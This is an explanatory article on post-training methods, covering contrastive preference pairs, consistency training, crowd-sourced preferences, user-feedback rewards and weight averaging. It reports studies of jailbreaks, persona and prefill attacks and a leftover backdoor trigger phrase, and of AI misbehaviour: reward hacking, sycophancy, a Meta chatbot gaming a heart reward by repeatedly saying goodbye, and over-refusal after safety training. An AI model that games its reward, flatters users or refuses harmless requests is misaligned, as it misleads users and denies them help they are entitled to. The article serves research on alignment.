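| Subordinate | 4 | 5 |

Training consequentialist and deontological models on refusals of harassment or crime pushed their general moral opinions in opposite directions, which would not be expected if both had learned the same generic persona. The perfect scores for virtue ethics are weaker evidence, because the starting model already tended to agree with it. The subordinate models did no better than chance, although the broad version scored low partly because it constantly hedged. The questionnaire is also limited to what a model endorses, and the charter experiments showed that a model can endorse one rule while acting on another.

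That gap is a problem for the persona hypothesis more generally. A model that had adopted the character of a charter-following dispatcher should not praise the charter and then hire the cheapest crew. The simplest form of the hypothesis also does not predict that stories about misaligned AIs would sometimes improve behaviour, as they did in OpenAI's experiment. Supporters can answer that the model treated those stories as warnings, or that later training selected a different character, but these are explanations after the fact.

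Del Pinal and colleagues offer a more testable hypothesis, that a constitution will carry over poorly if the character it describes had no robust and coherent representation in the model after pre-training. The weak results for the subordinate constitution fit this idea. Testing it properly would mean measuring how well a base model represents each character, predicting which constitution will hold up best on unfamiliar harms, and only then doing the safety training.

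## Making training pairs by contrast

Papers on post-training use "contrastive" in two senses. A contrastive loss, such as DPO's, compares two responses and favours one over the other, wherever they came from. Contrastive data are examples built to differ in one chosen respect, and developers can train on them with any loss, including the plain SFT loss. For example, a DPO run on two random samples from the same prompt uses a contrastive loss but not contrastive data.

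Two responses sampled from the same prompt are often about equally good, so an AI judge's choice between them can be almost random. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) proposed contrastive data as a way to address this weakness of AI feedback. In this approach, the difference between the responses is created deliberately.

### How RLCD builds a pair

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) starts with a pre-trained model and a set of conversations. For each conversation $x$, the developers write two prompts that differ only in the attribute they want. In the helpfulness task, the positive prompt $x^+$ ends with "Assistant (giving a helpful response):" and the negative prompt $x^-$ ends with "Assistant (giving an unhelpful response):". The model answers both, and the answer to the positive prompt automatically counts as the preferred one:

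$$y^+ \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x^+), \qquad y^- \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x^-)$$

No person or AI model reads the responses to label them. As in ordinary RLHF, the pairs then train a reward model, which scores the policy's responses during PPO.

In one example, a user who has been asking how to ruin someone's reputation wants to make an insulting claim about that person. With RLAIF, both responses helped the user do it, yet the judge gave one a 58% chance of being better. With RLCD, the positive prompt produced a response warning that the claim was probably false and could do serious damage, while the negative prompt produced one encouraging the user to go ahead.

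Yang and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. The quality of a response varies around a mean that depends on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge estimates each response's quality with a random error that has the same standard deviation. If both responses come from the same prompt, the judge labels 75% of pairs correctly, but only 53% of hard pairs, where the true qualities differ by at most 0.2.

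RLCD mislabels a pair only when the negative prompt produces the better response. If the two prompts' mean qualities differ by 3, about 2% of pairs are mislabelled, and hard pairs fall from about 11% of the data to about 1%.

Real prompts did not separate the responses nearly so well. The researchers checked the labels against a reward model trained on human preferences:

| Model that generated the pairs | Task | Correct labels, RLAIF | Correct labels, RLCD |
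|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Harmlessness | 44% | 54% |
| LLaMA-7B | Helpfulness | 56% | 68% |
| LLaMA-30B | Harmlessness | 46% | 60% |
| LLaMA-30B | Helpfulness | 66% | 74% |

Even RLCD's best result, 74%, is below the 75% that the simple model predicts for a judge. RLCD did better than the real judges because they were much less accurate than the simple model assumes.

### What the 2023 comparisons found

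The experiments tested writing harmless replies to often offensive conversations, helpful replies to requests for advice, and story outlines. LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B, early open models from Meta, generated the pairs, but RL always trained LLaMA-7B. GPT-4 compared 1,000 outputs per task. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred RLCD to RLAIF, and to a variant that kept RLCD's responses but used the RLAIF judge to relabel them.

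| Task | Against RLAIF, 7B data | Against relabelled pairs, 7B data | Against RLAIF, 30B data | Against relabelled pairs, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 84.8% | 86.0% | 60.3% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 85.4% | 86.3% | 47.8% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 78.5% | 88.8% | 35.9% | 36.4% |

With 7B data, RLCD beat the relabelled variant even though both used the same responses, so the labels made the difference. The 7B judge was too weak to label the pairs well, even with a wider gap between the responses. The larger judge's labels removed most of RLCD's advantage, and GPT-4 preferred the relabelled variant on outlines. With 30B data, human raters comparing 200 outputs per task scored RLCD and RLAIF almost level, slightly favouring RLCD on outlines.

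The positive wording alone does not explain RLCD's results. When Yang and colleagues let RLAIF sample both responses from the positive prompt, GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 71% to 90% of comparisons with 7B data. But these results are from 2023, and RLAIF's judges did worse than chance on harmlessness. Judges are now far more capable than LLaMA-30B, so the case for automatic labels is probably weaker.

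Automatic labels also have a drawback, which is that the reward model can pick up any difference between the two sets of responses, intended or not. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the wording of the prompts as similar as possible. In early trials, some of their prompts also mentioned politeness, and the policy quickly learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry". When they used prompts purely about harmlessness, the policy often gave harmless replies that were irrelevant to the conversation.

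Length may be another such difference. With 7B data, RLCD's answers on the helpfulness task averaged 118 tokens, compared with 35 for RLAIF's. Longer answers can be more helpful, but a judge biased towards longer answers would also inflate RLCD's win rate.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Unlike RLCD, which uses two prompts to make responses differ, consistency training uses them to make responses more alike. One prompt is a plain request, and the other is the same request with added text that should not change the response, such as the user's opinion or a jailbreak. *Position* (2026), which argues for self-consistency as a training goal, describes sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) as a failure of invariance. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer to a prompt $x$, and $g$ adds the user's opinion to the prompt, then $f(g(x))$ should equal $f(x)$.

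The version that works on outputs is bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), from Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. The model answers the clean prompt, and SFT then trains it to give that answer to the wrapped prompt:

$$y \sim \pi_{\text{init}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{wrapped}})$$

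Suppose the clean prompt is "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4" and the model answers B. The wrapped prompt adds that the user likes answer A, and training makes the model more likely to answer B anyway. Training uses the ordinary SFT loss, so the contrast is entirely in the prompts.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added a version that works on activations, the vectors a model computes at each layer for each token. Activation consistency training (ACT) minimises

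$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\text{init},t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and layer $l$. The clean activations come from the starting model and stay fixed. The average covers only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share, because training on every position made the model behave erratically. ACT never uses a response, only prompts.

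Both methods reduced sycophancy on multiple-choice questions where the user suggested a wrong answer. Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested answer 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 86.0% and reached 89.2% with BCT, while ACT's 86.7% was within the margin of error. The jailbreak results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were more dramatic:

| Training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildguardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
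|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

The DPO run used the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its answer to the jailbreak as the rejected one. Training this way protected the model against jailbreaks about as well as BCT did, but it lowered the same model's score on the sycophancy test from 86.0% to 73.0%.

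BCT improved safety but caused considerable over-refusal. Irpan and colleagues point out that the harmless test prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see less over-refusal. They expect that adding examples of acceptable borderline requests would help. They chose each model by a score that weighted safety and helpfulness equally, and some BCT runs with smaller safety gains refused less.

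A sycophancy test in which the user is always wrong gives a perfect score to a model that ignores every suggestion. Users are often right, though, and a model should then change its answer. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that consistency training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues to follow.

### Transfer between threats

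Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo against one kind of bias. The rate of biased reasoning fell by 86% on new tasks with the same bias, but by an average of 37% on other biases. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) extended the method to four new kinds of failure, then tested transfer between failures that are less closely related.

One is a persona attack, in which a user supplies up to 32 individually innocent biographical facts about, say, Hitler, and the model begins to answer as that person. With 32 facts, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took on harmful personas 93% of the time. After BCT on facts about Hitler alone, it took on none of the 44 personas in the test. Training on facts about Gandhi worked equally well, and the model also stopped answering as Marie Curie, so it had learned to disregard this kind of cue whoever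 the facts described.

BCT also removed the effect of prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply ("Yes, absolutely"). Losses on activations cannot do this, because a token's activations don't depend on later tokens. Text added after the prompt leaves the prompt's activations unchanged, so the loss has no difference to reduce.

In the frustration test, the user rejects the model's answers for up to 20 turns, and a judge scores how distressed its replies sound. BCT brought the scores close to zero, but all three losses on internal states raised them. The fourth threat was a trigger phrase left over from training on harmful data. BCT reduced misaligned answers to the phrase to nearly zero.

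The next table shows how training against one threat affected the others in Gemma 3 27B. Lower is better throughout. The sycophancy run used a loss on activations inside each layer, and the other two used BCT.

| Trained against | Sycophancy, relative to the untrained model | Jailbreak success rate | Frustration score (0–10) | Rise in compliance from prefills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
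| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Frustration training raised jailbreak success from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

They attribute the positive transfer to a more stable habit of refusing or not going along with misleading context. This is hard to reconcile with the jailbreak row, where training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but did not reduce jailbreaks on this model, so the transferred effect was not better resistance to jailbreaks. The table also covers a single model, and the training methods differ between rows, so it cannot show how much of each pattern is due to the threat and how much to the loss.

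### When the clean answer is already bad

Consistency training has no independent standard of good behaviour. Irpan and colleagues warn that it could make a model consistently unsafe, and in their jailbreak experiments they kept only requests that the model already refused when asked plainly. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to show one of four faults, producing 108 flawed models, before applying seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. The table gives the average change in the misbehaviour rate, in percentage points, with each average taken over 20 runs.

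| Fault | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on spurious correlations | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The increase in sycophancy was statistically significant for ACT, where 18 of the 20 runs failed to improve, but not for BCT.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference between this result and the earlier success to the clean answers. Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered clean prompts well. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so their clean answers were often sycophantic too, and training copied this into the wrapped answers. Suppose a model misbehaves on 80% of clean prompts and 60% of wrapped ones. Making the wrapped answers match the clean ones would raise the wrapped rate to 80%. If the wrapped rate had been 95%, the same training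 would have lowered it.

The explanation does not clearly cover one of the clean prompts, which only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The sycophantic outputs followed a rigid template of validation and praise, so perhaps the template appeared there too.

They also propose that consistency training removes brittle faults and strengthens stable ones. As evidence, they compared the training answers that two sizes of Llama produced for the same prompts. The KL divergence between the answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Reward hacking took many forms, from guessing test cases to repeating a question to meet a required count, while sycophancy nearly always looked the same.

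Part of the improvement did not come from consistency. As a control, Africa and Mani fine-tuned flawed models on their own most likely answers, with no second prompt and no selection. Reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points, while sycophancy fell by only 0.7. Self-refinement, in which the model revises its draft before training on it, raised sycophancy by 7.8 points. Training on a model's own text can therefore reduce some faults by itself, but it did not cause the rise in sycophancy under self-refinement.

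The danger is smaller for models that have already had preference training. Across the methods that generate new training answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned versions. Developers can therefore reduce the risk by dealing with sycophancy first. They would still need to test for other harm afterwards, because the average StrongREJECT score for harmful compliance rose from 0.003 to 0.113 and increased in 489 of 494 runs.

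### Hard negatives in code completion

RLCD makes the two responses in a pair easy to tell apart. Other methods use hard negatives, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) used hard negatives to stop small code models from inventing functions, arguments, variables and imports when filling a gap in a file.

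The correct answer to each gap was the code a developer had written. Three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.5, wrote plausible but wrong versions, for example by replacing one method name with an invented one. The researchers selected about 100,000 pairs and trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on them with three losses. DPO and ORPO used both versions in each pair, and SFT used only the correct one. The scores are the percentage of 1,950 held-out gaps that each model filled exactly as the developer had.

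| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 42.9 |
| SFT | 58.7 | 61.7 |
| ORPO | 59.7 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 13.3 | 24.2 |

Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's collapse to a failure to stop at the end of the gap. To check this, they cut each output to the correct number of lines. Cutting raised the 7B DPO model's score from 8.7 to 21.3 on another test, but only from 24.2 to 25.8 on the main benchmark. Unless most of the surplus text was within the lines they kept, running on too long explains little of the collapse on the main benchmark.

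A more likely cause is that DPO can lower the probability of a preferred response when it closely resembles the rejected one, as Razin and colleagues found. Hard negatives that differ from the correct code by a single name resemble it this closely. ORPO, whose SFT term works against this drop in probability, did well on the same pairs. Erfanian and colleagues did not measure the probabilities, so this explanation remains a guess.

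The success of SFT is also weaker evidence for the value of hard negatives than the paper's title implies, since the SFT loss does not include them. The researchers argue that hard negatives still help indirectly, by identifying difficult gaps, but the main run did not select gaps by difficulty. In a separate experiment, they trained the 7B model on 5,000 examples whose wrong versions had fooled few, some or most of a panel of AI judges. The scores were 32.7, 37.4 and 37.7, all below the untrained model's 42.9. With about 16,600 examples per group, the difference between groups shrank to less than a point. Most of the 19-point gain from SFT therefore seems to come from training on 100,000 pieces of correct code.

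## Learning from crowds that disagree

Researchers who train a model to fill gaps in code can mark the developer's own version as correct, but questions about politics, risk or tone often have no correct answer, and raters disagree because they want different things. An ordinary reward model cannot represent these differences because its training data contain prompts, responses and votes but nothing about the voters. It therefore fits a single score per response to everyone's votes combined.

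Standard methods for merging crowd labels are similarly limited because they generally assume that every item has one true label, so they treat a dissenting vote as a mistake. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods, which range from majority voting to models that estimate how often each annotator errs.

### How pooling hides a minority

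Suppose 70% of raters belong to one group and 30% to another. Answer X appeals to 95% of the larger group and 5% of the smaller one, while answer Y appeals to 65% of both. The winner depends on how a developer combines these rates:

| Rule | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all raters | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Average of the two groups' rates | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Product of the two groups' rates | 0.05 | 0.42 |
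| Rate in the less favourable group | 0.05 | 0.65 |

Pooling corresponds to the first row, the only one where X wins. To apply any other rule, a developer has to know or infer which group each vote came from.

X also wins direct comparisons. If raters who like only one answer choose it, and the rest choose at random, X wins 51.5% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then gives X a reward only 0.06 higher than Y's. But if the reference model assigns both answers equal probability, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.05$ would produce X 77% of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) calls this effect preference collapse, in which strong optimisation amplifies majority views and reduces the variety of responses.

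Pooling raters' preferences over more than two answers can rank the majority's favourite second. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on evenly sampled pairs ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting score that here equals an answer's average chance of beating each of the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so the reward model puts B first although most raters prefer A.

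The majority could change this result by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's average would then fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Votes also don't measure how much an answer matters to each person. In one of their examples, a chatbot gives college advice to mostly high-income students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users each gain 1 point when the chatbot omits the grants and 20% each lose 10, omitting them wins 80% of the votes but leaves users 1.2 points worse off on average.

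Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a range of possible scores for each response, so that a wide range indicates hidden disagreement. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had been instructed to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The method detected the conflict without data on which instruction each rater had followed. Penalising responses with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour jailbroken responses, though this result does not show how a trained policy would behave.

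*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) tested ways of handling disagreement between raters in fine-tuning, using 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people. Preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO, so the training method mattered far more than how the ratings were combined.

### Principles from a public vote

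A crowd can also influence training before anyone labels a response. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used the online platform Polis to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements.

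Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to their voting patterns. The researchers then ranked each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus, the product of the groups' estimated agreement rates:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The effective cut-off was 0.723, so even answer Y, at 0.42, would have failed. With two groups, a statement could reach the cut-off with about 85% agreement in each. The researchers chose this value only to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. The product also depends on the number of groups, so 85% agreement in each of three groups would give only 0.61.

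After merging similar statements, the researchers turned them into instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful" and trained a model with the usual Constitutional AI steps. The crowd changed the principles, but an AI model still applied them and the loss functions stayed the same. The researchers also trained a second model with Anthropic's constitution, using the same training data, settings and random seeds.

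| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The models were about equally capable. Raters judged the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, by a margin equivalent to winning 53% of comparisons. The public model was less biased in all nine categories of BBQ, a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question lacks the information needed to answer it.

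Since only the constitution differed, the comparison is good evidence that the text affected bias. About half of the ideas appeared in both constitutions, but the public one emphasised impartiality and accessibility more and had more positively phrased principles. The comparison is weaker evidence for the value of consulting the public, because a small team that wrote a similar text might have achieved the same reduction in bias.

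The public model also matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's principles on impartiality led it to decline to give opinions more often.

The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. Their tests show an effect on bias and little change in capability, but not whether the participants or other Americans would approve of how the public model applied the participants' principles.

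A vote on a rule can also mix a judgement about what should happen with a judgement about which behaviour would bring it about. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) separated these judgements for conversations about mental health. Around 600 members of the US public helped set objectives, and seven mental-health experts wrote rules for achieving them. The initial objectives came from statements with high support even in the least favourable group, as in the last rule of the table for X and Y. Overall support for the final sets was 96% to 98%, with at least 92% support in every demographic group.

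Konya and colleagues then produced a reward by having GPT-4o grade responses against the experts' rules. On 65 responses, this reward correlated at 0.84 with experts' judgements of whether the response met the objectives. The researchers did not train a model on the reward, so its resistance to overoptimisation is unknown.

### Rewarding agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, applies a similar idea to individual pieces of text. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes. The system publishes notes that are found helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, an approach researchers call bridging.

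Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe the model at the core of the system. It predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generously this user rates. $f_u$ represents the user's viewpoint, which the algorithm infers from past ratings, and $f_n$ represents how strongly the note appeals to one side. The algorithm uses $i_n$, the part of the note's appeal that viewpoint does not explain, as the helpfulness score.

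For answers X and Y, let $\mu$ and $i_u$ be zero, and let the larger group have a viewpoint of +1 and the smaller group −1. X's ratings of 0.95 and 0.05 then give $i_n = 0.50$ and $f_n = 0.45$. Y gets 0.65 from both groups, so its $i_n$ is 0.65 and its $f_n$ is zero. Y wins because the viewpoint term accounts for much of X's popularity.

The result depends on where zero falls on the viewpoint scale. If the viewpoints were +0.6 and −1.4, which average zero across all raters, the same ratings would give X an $i_n$ of 0.68, and the rule would give the same result as pooling. A developer who uses $i_n$ as a reward therefore needs to check that the fit does not centre the scale on the majority.

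Li and colleagues propose training a reward model to predict how different types of user would rate a new note. The note's expected $i_n$, calculated from these predicted ratings, would be the reward in what they call reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF). The crowd's ratings would change the reward, and they hope the policy would learn to write notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful, including on new posts.

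They warn that a policy could learn to write persuasive but false notes if ratings don't match accuracy perfectly. It could also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding variety as well as the predicted score.

Training a model on the bridging score apparently remains untested. In a field experiment from November 2025 to January 2026, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, had an AI system write 1,614 notes for Community Notes. They used prompts and web searches and did not train a model on the ratings. In February 2026, a new feature let users and AI draft notes together. Keith Coleman of Community Notes described it as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback" (Engadget, *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*, 2026), but his description does not establish that anyone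 has trained a model on the bridging score.

The field experiment does show that prompting alone can be quite effective. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. Left-leaning raters favoured them by almost as much, but right-leaning raters by only about 0.01. A higher average score can therefore hide uneven gains across viewpoints.

The system published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. This may be partly because AI writers could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, so their notes had less time to collect ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. But raters who criticised AI notes were more likely to call them unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

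### Users' reactions as a reward

Many products already collect user reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a response with a heart. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return the following week.

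The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. They randomly assigned live users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
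| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages, so the 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The model also learned to exploit the reward. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly while the user was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, so some of the damage had begun before the researchers saw obvious gaming.

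In this method, the crowd supplies both the labels and part of the reward. Han and colleagues claim that the reward model predicts how users will react to new models, and they checked this on ten models that had not been trained directly to earn hearts. The average predicted score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which live users gave hearts. This is strong evidence that the reward model can be used to compare ordinary updates, but not that its score is safe to optimise.

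The live test measured real reactions from new conversations, which few studies of post-training do, but it measured the same signal that the training rewarded. Hearts don't show whether an answer was true, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely like refusals. Pooling is a further limit, because an extra heart counts the same whether it comes from a group that already likes the chatbot or one that does not.

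### Citations as community feedback

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, also call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback, but their reward does not measure agreement across viewpoints. They paired scientific papers from the same field and period and labelled the one with significantly more citations as better. A citation count adds up citations from the whole community, so an idea that divides researchers can be labelled better than one with broader but milder support.

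The researchers trained models with GRPO on 720,341 pairs of papers to predict the winner from titles and abstracts. The table shows the results for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as training | 69.7% | 82.7% |
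| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Physics citations, after training on computer science only | 64.4% | 70.9% |

These tests measure the claimed transfer to later papers, other fields and other signs of approval. The gains also persisted in comparisons between papers linked to the same faculty member and matched by time and topic, so the fame of an author or institution does not fully explain them. Physics scores were lower with transfer than with training on all fields, which raised the score to 81.2%.

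Tong and colleagues next used a smaller trained judge as a reward model for a policy that proposes research ideas. The policy samples several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its share of wins. A panel of three language models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter policy's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. The win rate was still 73.0% when an untrained judge supplied the rewards, so most of the gain over an even split did not require citation data.

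The evidence that training improved the ideas is also weaker than the evidence that it improved the judge, because no researcher carried out the ideas and the panel might share the judge's preference for proposals that sound important.

### Serving people with different preferences

Bridging scores, hearts and citations all produce a single reward, so everyone gets the same policy. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that training on varied feedback can still lose disagreement if it reduces several acceptable answers to one target. A simulation in *Crowd-SFT* (Sotiropoulos, Thottungal Valapu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem. The method divides people into groups, each of which fine-tunes a copy of a model. It then keeps the best copy for the next round and awards points to the contributors.

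In tests on language models, the researchers used comments labelled by emotion in place of a live crowd. Keeping the best of three copies in each round brought the output up to 55% closer to a target emotion than training one model once. But the researchers chose the best copies using the same distance measure they reported, which favours the method. In a separate simulation based on film ratings, the target was the taste of one randomly chosen user. The contributors differed, but the procedure rewarded them for moving the model towards that user's taste.

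Whether a model should give everyone the same answer depends on the goal. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three goals. Overton pluralism means presenting a range of reasonable views, distributional pluralism means matching how common each view is, and steerable pluralism means adapting to a chosen person or group. The paper also recommends that developers specify whose judgements define success, because a model can match a country's average and still misrepresent a subgroup.

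Adapting to individuals requires labels from them, and AI models that simulate people's choices are less accurate for some people than others. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proposes collecting human labels where they are expected to increase people's welfare most. When the method prioritised a chosen group and poorly represented people, human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on AI labels and training only on true labels. Preference prediction also improved for people absent from training, a direct test of generalisation.

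Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, measured both prediction and behaviour, though in simulated driving and robot tasks and not with language models. Their method represents each behaviour as a vector $\phi(\tau)$, subtracts the rejected behaviour's vector from the preferred one's, and finds the main directions $w_j$ in which these differences vary. A new user answers a few comparisons, which determine the weights $k_j$ in a personal reward:

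$$\hat r(\tau) = \Big(\sum_j k_j w_j\Big)^{\!\top} \phi(\tau)$$

RL then trains a policy for that user. The new user decides how to combine the reward components learned from the crowd. The method can work without annotators' identities, but Kalra and colleagues also tested a version that used them. In the kitchen simulation, each user wanted a robot to do one task, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle.

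| Possible tasks | Preference accuracy, anonymous | Preference accuracy, with identities | Task success, anonymous | Task success, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.4% | 100.0% | 33.4% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 82.7% | 84.1% | 24.3% | 79.9% |
| 4 | 72.2% | 78.4% | 4.6% | 66.1% |

With three tasks, the two versions predicted preferences almost equally well, but the robot trained on anonymous data succeeded less than a third as often. Testing the reward alone would have missed nearly all of this difference.

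The researchers also used simpler driving and reaching tasks to test users whose goals were absent from training. After 30 comparisons from a new user, the anonymous version correctly predicted 78.0% of that user's remaining choices in driving and 94.3% in reaching. It also earned more reward in both tasks than an earlier method that used identities. Each simulated user cared about only one objective, and some goals in the reaching task were opposites. Because the method keeps both directions of every $w_j$, it may already have been able to represent a new user whose goal was the opposite of a training user's. Real people combine many preferences and sometimes change them, which would make the test considerably harder.

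## Averaging the weights of several models

Training a separate policy for every user, as in the robot experiments, takes a full RL run per user. Training a few models and averaging their weights takes less compute.

Averaging has no loss of its own and requires no training data. Developers apply it to models they have already trained with another objective, such as the reward-model loss or KL-penalised RL. Anything the averaged model has learned about good behaviour comes from those objectives and their labels, and averaging only affects how much of it the model retains.

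### Why averaging usually destroys a network

A network's output does not change linearly with its weights, so averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. For example, a small network might have two hidden units, each of which multiplies the input by one weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by a second weight. The network outputs the sum of the two units' results. In network A, the first unit has weights 1 and 1 and the second has −1 and −1, so the output always equals the input. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so it computes the same function. Averaging A and B sets all four weights to zero, and the resulting network outputs zero for every input.

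Real networks have thousands of interchangeable units in each layer, and two networks trained from different random starting points are very unlikely to arrange them the same way. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which averaging networks that shared no training caused a catastrophic drop in accuracy. Other researchers have tried reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging.

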